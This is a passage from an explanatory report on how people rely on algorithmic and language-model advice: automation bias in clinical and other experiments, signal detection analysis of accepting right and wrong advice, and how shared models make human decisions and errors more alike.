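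The trade-off looked steepest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation was 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for breakdowns, although the breakdown figure came from only two of them. One plausible explanation is that people who still have to choose an action must keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over. For example, a doctor who sees "give antibiotics" can act without thinking about the patient, whereas a doctor who sees a 30% risk of sepsis has to think about the patient before deciding on treatment.

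A moderate amount of automation isn't always best. Suppose that having a hospital's system recommend treatments prevents one extra mistake in every 100 cases when the system works but causes 20 extra mistakes when it fails. The hospital would make fewer mistakes overall if the system failed in fewer than about 5% of cases. If many hospitals shared the system, each might decide to use its recommendations for this reason, but a failure could affect them all on the same day and leave none able to help the others.

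The meta-analysis measured failure as a complete breakdown, after which people had to do the task by hand, and this limits what it shows about operators who receive recommendations. A valuer whose software crashes knows that something is wrong, but a mistaken estimate of $460,000 looks like any other estimate. The researchers counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of reduced awareness of the situation. Awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, but that correlation was weaker, at −0.29, and only five of the 11 experiments showed a loss of awareness.

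The correlations also show only the direction of an effect, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how many extra mistakes to expect, and most of the participants were students. More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. They therefore have reservations about using experimental results to forecast performance in any reasonably complex workplace, and would prefer to derive design principles from the evidence inductively. The meta-analysis gives a hospital good reason to test how its staff cope when a system fails, but it can't replace that test.

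### Telling good advice from bad

An organisation can change how often operators accept advice without making them better at recognising mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using signal detection theory, a method for studying how well people distinguish a signal, in this case correct advice, from noise. The model applies to yes-or-no questions on which the operator forms an opinion before seeing the algorithm's answer.

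If the two agree, the operator keeps that answer. If they disagree, one of them must be right, and the operator has to decide which. Let h be the rate at which the operator accepts right advice that contradicts their own view, and f the rate at which they accept wrong advice. If the operator alone is right with probability pH, the algorithm is right with probability pA, and their errors are independent, then:

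accuracy = pH·pA + pH(1 − pA)(1 − f) + (1 − pH)·pA·h

The formula adds up the three ways to reach a correct answer. The operator and the algorithm may both be right, the operator may be right and reject wrong advice, or the operator may be wrong and accept correct advice.

In a hypothetical case, an operator is right 75% of the time and an algorithm 85%. Both are right in 63.75% of cases and both are wrong in 3.75%. Only the algorithm is right in 21.25% of cases, and only the operator in 11.25%. The operator's response to contrary advice therefore affects the remaining 32.5% of cases. The table shows the resulting accuracy, with a more accurate algorithm for comparison.

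| Right advice accepted (h) | Wrong advice accepted (f) | Accuracy if the algorithm is right 85% of the time | Accuracy if the algorithm is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.35 | 0.20 | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 84.0% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 91.9% | 95.6% |

Suppose an operator accepts correct contrary advice at a rate h of 0.35 and wrong contrary advice at a rate f of 0.20, close to the averages Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets. The operator's accuracy with advice is then 80.2%, better than without it but worse than the algorithm's 85%. Accepting 90% of all contrary advice, right or wrong, raises accuracy to 84%. Keeping h at 0.9 while cutting f to 0.2 raises it to 91.9%, higher than either the operator or the algorithm alone.

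If an operator accepts right and wrong advice equally often, their accuracy with the algorithm's help will be between their own 75% and the algorithm's 85%, so greater general trust cannot raise it above 85%. To do better than the algorithm alone, the operator must accept right advice more often than wrong advice, and by a large enough margin. If they accept wrong advice at a rate (f) of 0.2, they must accept right advice at a rate (h) above about 0.58.

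Signal detection theory measures the two effects separately. The ability to tell right advice from wrong is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve. The general tendency to reject advice is c = −½(z(h) + z(f)), so a negative c means a tendency to accept it. An operator who accepts 90% of both right and wrong advice (h = f = 0.9) is very willing to accept advice (c ≈ −1.3) but can't tell right from wrong (d′ = 0). If the operator accepted only 20% of wrong advice (f = 0.2), d′ would be about 2.1.

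Whether operators should accept more advice depends on the task. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time without help, while the algorithm was right 87% of the time. They would have gained a lot by following it more often, even without learning to recognise its mistakes. In another, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative and were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the algorithm, so following it indiscriminately would have made them less accurate.

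As algorithms improve, telling good advice from bad becomes less valuable. An operator who accepts 90% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice beats the 85% algorithm by 6.9 percentage points, but beats a 95% algorithm by only 0.6. Telling good advice from bad matters most, relative to general trust, when the operator and the algorithm are about equally accurate, and less when the algorithm is much more accurate.

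Correlated errors also limit what an operator can add. In the extreme case, an operator who is right 75% of the time is wrong whenever the 85% algorithm is. The two then never disagree when the algorithm makes a mistake, so even perfect judgement about when to follow the algorithm's advice can't raise accuracy above 85%. Valuers who have never seen the inside of a house may be in this position, because neither they nor the model have information about the cracks.

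A warning to be more careful may therefore do little good if it lowers both h and f. To accept more right advice and less wrong advice, operators usually need evidence relevant to the particular case and enough time to use it.

This matters even more when many people receive the same advice. Suppose ten operators, each right 75% of the time on their own, all see the same wrong recommendation. With f at 0.2, each has a 25% chance of being wrong already and a 15% chance of being persuaded, so a 40% chance of giving the wrong answer. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10,000. With f at 0.9, that chance rises to 46%. The calculation assumes that the operators make mistakes and accept advice independently of one another, which is less likely if they all have the same training and quota.

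## Do people follow wrong advice or ignore right advice?

People accept wrong advice at very different rates in different experiments. In one study, dermatologists gave up a right answer for wrong advice about one time in seven. In another, only one family doctor in ten disagreed with a wrong diagnosis. The use of right advice varies just as widely. The same dermatologists accepted it only a tenth of the time when it contradicted them, whereas users of a chatbot followed 93% of its right answers.

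### The early experiments

In the flying experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, students followed about 65% of the automated aid's wrong recommendations.

In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias. Where they could pool the results, wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. For example, doctors who would get 20 cases in 100 wrong on their own would get about 25 wrong if the advice was wrong every time. The 26% is the increase over mistakes that people would have made anyway, so it isn't directly comparable to the students' 65%, which counts every wrong recommendation that students followed.

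Doctors have also followed wrong advice in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, describes a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

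In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues to be the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast scan looks. With each scan they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions.

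The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
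| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience hardly affected accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct rating, but they still got over half of these mammograms wrong.

Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to real clinics. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the scans correctly on their own, for instance, then right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 45, which together make up the 60-point gap.

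An eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service compared reading with and without AI, using 60 examinations. The researchers deliberately included an unusually large number that the AI got wrong. For cancers the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Missing a cancer because the AI didn't flag it is an omission error, which may be harder to guard against than following a wrong suggestion because the reader sees nothing to disagree with.

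A colleague may mislead people as easily as an algorithm does. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians saw the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. If that holds generally, a shared algorithm is more dangerous than a mistaken colleague mainly because its mistakes reach more people.

### Wrong answers from language models

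A language model can give its advice as a fluent argument, which may be harder to resist than a bare category. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

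Physicians offered the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

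The averages understate the gap between the groups on the cases with errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group averaged about 62% on the other three, some 23 points below the first group. But every physician could consult the model, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. Sánchez points out that it also can't show the course was useless, because no untrained physicians took part.

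Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool for one defined part of a task, as people do with a calculator. In three experiments with 1,372 people, they adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

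Some participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. They consulted it on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, when the chatbot was right, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot, and when it was wrong, accuracy was 15 points lower. People with the chatbot were also more confident, even after mistakes. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, participants followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

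These people were poor at recognising wrong advice, but following the chatbot could still have been a reasonable policy. They gained 25 points when it was right and lost 15 when it was wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, any chatbot that was right more than 37.5% of the time would raise their average score.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people with access to AI still admit when they don't know something. Across five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

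In one of the first two experiments, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask it declined 3%. In the later experiments, when no money depended on the answers, access to the model cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with the model attempted more questions and still got fewer right, so some must have abandoned answers that would have been right. Advice that appeared automatically had a similar effect to advice people asked for, with people declining 1% of the questions when they saw it and 35% when they didn't.

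One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without the model, their confidence averaged 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so they had a fairly good idea of how little they knew. With the model, their confidence averaged 75.9, but they got 10% right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who doesn't know what color the turtle is could reasonably expect a language model to know, and stronger models often answered most of the six questions correctly. How confident people became is harder to defend. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right.

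Adding sources to an answer helps people accept right advice but can also make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone. They then saw a language model's answer with the texts it cited, judged whether those texts supported the answer, and could change their own.

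The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and abandoned their own answer 35% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

Within those averages, physicians followed the model's advice much more often when they thought it had support. They accepted right advice 77% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they also abandoned a right answer for wrong advice in 15 of 23 cases when they thought the advice had support, compared with two of 25 when they thought it had none. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had convincing sources, so physicians may have judged sources more favorably when the answer seemed plausible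 for other reasons.

People can also doubt advice and accept it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians (59 of them nurses) 21 short cases, each with a recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were right, and the clinicians learned after each case whether they had chosen correctly. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, although on average they reported less trust in the wrong ones.

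The participants still made the right choice in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation. Nurses don't usually make the final diagnosis, so the study is weaker evidence about people who do.

### When people ignore good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Those who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

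In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people revising an estimate moved further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm than towards advice they thought came from other people. They called this "algorithm appreciation". It is compatible with the aversion to algorithms that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because Dietvorst's participants had just seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg's mostly hadn't seen how it performed. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

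Some doctors have gained little from access to a model that outscored them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model the wrong questions. The trial didn't test either explanation.

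Küper, Lodde and colleagues found even stronger resistance in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). The 223 dermatologists in the study, recruited mostly through the professional association of German dermatologists, each classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, then saw an AI system's advice and could reconsider. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, people adopted 34% of such advice.

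The dermatologists also kept 487 of the 569 right answers that the advice contradicted. They abandoned right answers 14% of the time, slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones, so they seem to have resisted wrong advice mainly because they resisted all advice. On a broader measure of reliance, however, Küper and colleagues found that the dermatologists relied a little more on right advice than on wrong advice. Overall, the system raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point.

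People may stick to their own answers because they overrate them, even if they don't particularly distrust AI. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. Yet the same people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Someone who checks less and still overrates their own opinion could both miss what a proper check would have found and reject advice that was right.

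The most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that a technical fault had caused the county's screening tool to show staff some wrong risk scores on real calls. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the call itself and the county's records about the family.

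People who follow advice selectively may do so in a biased way. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people saw a prediction about a public employee from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert when other information contradicted the prediction. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

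The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

### Why the results differ

No experiment has varied all the likely causes together, so the table below partly relies on comparisons between studies of different people and tasks.

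| Condition | Likely effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operators answer before seeing the advice | They may accept less advice, both right and wrong | Weak, because results vary widely among studies that do this |
| Operators have just seen the system make a mistake | They accept less advice, including right advice | Moderate, mainly from forecasting experiments |
| The system is rarely wrong | Wrong advice affects fewer decisions, but operators may catch a smaller share of it | Strong for the first effect, weaker for the second |
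| Operators can easily check the advice | They reject more wrong advice | Moderate, from one field study and indirect comparisons |
| Sources or explanations make the advice look convincing | They accept more advice, both right and wrong | Moderate for sources, mixed for explanations |
| Operators have more expertise | They reject more wrong advice, and sometimes more right advice | Moderate, from several experiments |
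| Operators have other tasks or little time | They miss more of the system's failures | Moderate for monitoring, weak for accepting advice |
| Operators gain or lose money by their accuracy | They accept somewhat less wrong advice | Moderate for small sums online, unknown for professional work |

People who answer before seeing advice have their own view to defend, which may be why Küper and colleagues' dermatologists changed so few answers. But Chanda and colleagues' physicians also answered first, and they adopted right advice over six times as often. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* reports an online survey in which 50 family doctors (GPs) assessed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool.

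GPs' accuracy rose from 73.6% to 86.8% when the tool's advice was right, but only 10% of them correctly disagreed when it was wrong. GPs who knew more about dermatology were better at rejecting its mistakes. The order of the opinions may matter less than expected. In a 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

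Unless researchers record a person's first answer, they can't tell whether wrong advice persuaded that person or whether they would have made the same mistake alone. This helps explain why accuracy fell by only 15 points in Shaw and Nave's research even though people followed wrong advice about 80% of the time. Some would have got those questions wrong anyway, and some never consulted the chatbot.

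Most of these experiments also use advice that is wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough errors to study. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. If those rates held, their overall accuracy would be 62% with a system that was wrong 30% of the time and 77% with one that was wrong 5% of the time.

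*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) tested a system with a more realistic error rate. Pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without the system, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). By the researchers' strict definition, pathologists harmfully adopted the system's error in 12 readings, or a tenth of its errors and 0.2% of all assisted readings. The system improved diagnoses more often than it made them worse. So rare errors don't always lead people to stop checking, at least during a trial.

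The effort of checking advice may explain more than general attitudes to AI. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to something a doctor can inspect quickly. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants, for example, doctors with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. But when a language model proposes a diagnosis for a complex case, checking it can take as much reasoning as making the diagnosis. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the trials differ in many other ways.

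An explanation doesn't necessarily make advice easier to check. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (also summarised in *AI Consilium*), biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Warning people when a particular recommendation may be wrong could be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* showed some of its 72 physicians ChatGPT's general record on tests and a rating of how accurate each recommendation was likely to be, based on the judgement of three other language models. With errors planted in half the cases, these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

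Expertise gives people another way to check advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to assess four children's records each, two of them with an AI tool. When the tool was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, while trainees were never right. Judging from the percentages, only ten decisions involved wrong advice, four of them by trainees, so the difference could easily be much smaller in a larger study. Expertise can also make people too reluctant to change their minds. In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, even though most of the advice that contradicted their own judgment was right.

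Workload clearly affects how well people monitor a system, as Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation showed, but its effect on whether they accept advice is less certain. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with time pressure, a chatbot's correct answers made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while its wrong answers still made them less accurate. A busy operator may therefore benefit more from good advice but also have less time to catch bad advice.

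Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one and left their pay unchanged if they declined to answer. In one of these experiments, participants with access to the model consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the incentives, and the share they got right rose from 10% to 17%. They still did worse than people without the model, who got 33% right for the same pay. Shaw and Nave also found that pay and feedback on each question didn't eliminate the harm from wrong advice.

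Doctors and caseworkers have far more at stake than 10 cents, but that won't necessarily make them more willing to reject wrong advice. Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study lost the same amount for a wrong answer whether or not it came from the model. But where operators have to defend only their overrides, higher stakes may give them more reason to accept a doubtful recommendation.

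## Does shared advice make decisions and errors more alike?

Taking good advice usually makes a person more accurate. But when everyone takes the same advice, they also share its mistakes, so a group can do worse at a task even as each member does better. How much this matters depends on how heavily people rely on the advice and how their decisions are then used.

### Ten valuers who mix in the same estimate

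Suppose ten valuers value a house separately. Each is typically off by $10,000, none tends to go too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. A shared model then gives all of them an estimate that is typically off by $5,000. Each valuer reports a mixture of the two figures, with a weight of w on the model's estimate and 1 − w on their own. With errors in thousands of dollars, the mean squared errors are:

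one valuer's report = 100(1 − w)² + 25w²

average of the ten reports = 10(1 − w)² + 25w²

Averaging the reports cuts the valuers' part of the squared error to a tenth but leaves the model's part unchanged, because the model's error is the same in every report.

| Weight on the estimate | Error of one report | Error of the average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.29 | 53 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16.4 |
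| 1 | 25 | 25 |

A valuer minimizes their own error with a weight of 0.8, which cuts it from 100 to 20. If all ten do this, the error of their average rises from 10 to 16.4. The average would be most accurate with a weight of about 0.29, but each valuer's own error would then be 53, so a valuer whose clients look only at individual results has no reason to choose it.

The estimate is as accurate as the average of four valuers, so a lender who has it and ten separate valuations should count it as four opinions out of 14, a weight of 0.29. But if each valuer has already counted the estimate as four opinions against their own one, a lender who averages the ten valuations counts it as 40 opinions against the valuers' ten.

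The spread of the reports would also fall from about $10,000 to $2,000, while their average would typically be off by about $4,000 instead of $3,200. A lender who took close agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the average more, even though it was less accurate.

The calculation assumes that the valuers know how accurate they and the model are, and that their errors are unrelated to the model's. If the valuers already shared mistakes, perhaps because they all trained in the same way, their average would have been less accurate and they would have less accuracy to lose. The loss also disappears if the model is good enough. If its estimate were typically off by less than about $3,500, the average of the ten would improve even if each valuer chose the weight that was best for them alone. With 100 valuers, the model would have to be off by less than about $1,000.

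A lender who orders a single valuation benefits from the model and isn't harmed if other valuers use it too. Shared use causes a loss only when someone pools several judgements, compares them, or competes with others who use the same advice, as the two firms do in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring theorem.

A person who ignores good advice may therefore help the group. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study accepted only a tenth of the correct advice that contradicted them, so they made many avoidable mistakes. But a patient who consulted two of them would have got nearly independent opinions.

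### What people know that the system doesn't

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, studied the same problem with a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation. They were interested in "unique human knowledge", the knowledge that people have and an AI system lacks. One simple way to measure it is to count the cases that a person gets right and the system gets wrong.

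In experiments by Fügener and colleagues, people who received AI advice became more accurate, but their choices became more similar and their unique knowledge shrank. When the researchers used the experimental data to simulate crowds, those with AI advice were far less effective than those without it. The researchers compare the advised people to the Borg, the cyborgs in *Star Trek*, who perform well but have no individuality.

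An invented example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without advice, each person is right 75% of the time on the cases the system gets right and 60% of the time on those it gets wrong. With advice, those figures become 97% and 20%. The example assumes that people make their mistakes independently, apart from the influence of the advice and the difficulty of the cases.

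| Out of 100 cases | Without advice | With shared advice |
|---|---|---|
| One person is right | 72 | 82 |
| One person is right and the system is wrong | 12 | 4 |
| A majority of 11 people is right | 92 | 80 |

With advice, each person gets ten more cases right, but a majority vote of the 11 people gets 12 fewer right. Without it, the majority can correct individual mistakes, including in most of the cases that the system gets wrong. Advice makes the vote almost always match the system's answer, so the other ten people add almost no accuracy.

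Fügener and colleagues suggest personalising the advice, which worked well in their tests for both individuals and crowds. If people don't all receive the same advice, they need not all move towards the same answer. A hospital's system could, for example, advise each doctor only on the kinds of case that doctor tends to get wrong, so that some doctors would still judge each case unaided.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment that gives a loose parallel. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests sensibly between resources. In some groups every agent saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of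 5.12 jobs when their agents saw the same number and 7.25 when the numbers differed. The agents sent almost the same total number of requests to the more popular resource in both conditions, but these requests were spread more evenly across groups when the numbers differed.

These agents gained because they needed to do different things, whereas ten valuers all need to find the same price. Personalised advice also brings back some of the variation that shared algorithms are supposed to remove. A customer could reasonably object if the quality of a decision depended on which version of the advice the operator happened to get.

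Protecting people's unique knowledge is useful only when they have some. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of clinicians and AI models did best on written cases because the two made different errors. But University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* found that adding human judgement to the AI predictions about these ventures made them less accurate.

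The valuers' calculation can produce either result. If each valuer were typically off by $50,000 instead of $10,000, the best weighting of the ten valuations and the model's estimate would have an error of 22.7, only slightly better than the estimate's own 25. An equally weighted average of all 11 figures would be far less accurate than the estimate alone. As systems improve, they may outperform people by this much in more professions, and the loss of independent human judgement will then harm clients less.

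### Whether a second supplier helps

An organisation might hope to avoid shared errors by buying from a different supplier. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different language models make different mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For pairs of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer, looking only at questions that both got wrong.

On a public set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On another set with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, tended to make more similar errors. When a Google model and one from a company called Writer were both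 wrong, they gave the same answer over 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best products may therefore get a less independent second opinion than one who picks two mediocre ones. But models can make similar errors without sharing a defect, because some wrong answers are nearly right and two competent people might well choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

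They also simulated a job market using real résumés, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants on its model's ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the firms used 20 different language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model and the same job description, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore left far fewer people without an interview than using one model, but many more than independent choices would have. Some of those people may have been unsuitable.

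Kim and colleagues then limited each firm to one hire and let applicants choose between offers. Firms' chances of hiring the applicants whom human raters had scored highest were lowest when all firms used the same model. Their chances were best when they used the newest models from several companies, even though those models made more similar errors than a random selection of models. In this simulation, the gain from more accurate models outweighed the loss from less variety. Applicants who got jobs did better when all firms used one model, because the same people received most of the offers and could pick the employer they liked best.

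In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that consulting all three models is little better than consulting one.

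Part of that correlation comes from the way Spiro measured errors, because a surprising event pushes everyone's errors in the same direction. If three forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 80 percentage points, even if they reasoned independently and 20% was the best possible forecast. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the models share a bias, and comparing it with the human figures is fair only if the questions were similar.

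Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had started to copy the models. On 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the human forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers. But they were moving towards the right answers too, and after allowing for this, Spiro found no clear influence from the models. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated.

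This result is weak evidence for other reasons too. The second set of human forecasts dates from early 2023, before any of the three models existed. The forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. An ordinary operator whose system outperforms them has much more reason to defer.

People can run into the same problem on a small scale when they ask a second chatbot to check the first. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how often this happens, but agreement between chatbots from two companies doesn't guarantee that they are right.

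### Shared data and shared models

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues studied why systems fail the same people by building several models and varying what they had in common. They used data on individuals from three datasets used in fairness research. When the models shared training data, they more often failed the same individuals. Sharing data also made failures more concentrated in particular racial groups, but this effect was generally smaller. Checking only the average results for each group could therefore miss much of the problem.

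Sharing a foundation model had less consistent effects, which surprised the researchers. They adapted CLIP, which handles images, and RoBERTa, which handles text, to several tasks each. Some adapted versions failed the same people more often than separately built models would have, and others didn't. Much depended on the method of adaptation. Linear probing leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its output, while fine-tuning adjusts the foundation model itself. Linear probing consistently led to more uniform failures.

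Two hospitals whose products use the same foundation model won't necessarily share all of its errors, particularly if their suppliers have adapted it heavily. Entirely separate models may also share errors if their suppliers trained them on the same patient records. A buyer who wants an independent second opinion therefore needs to ask what data a model was trained on, as well as who supplies it.

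### One vendor and many employers

In data from the hiring-software vendor pymetrics, different models could assess the same person's applications to several employers, but the models used much the same information. Applicants play short online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics keeps an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor set of results can count against the applicant in several applications.

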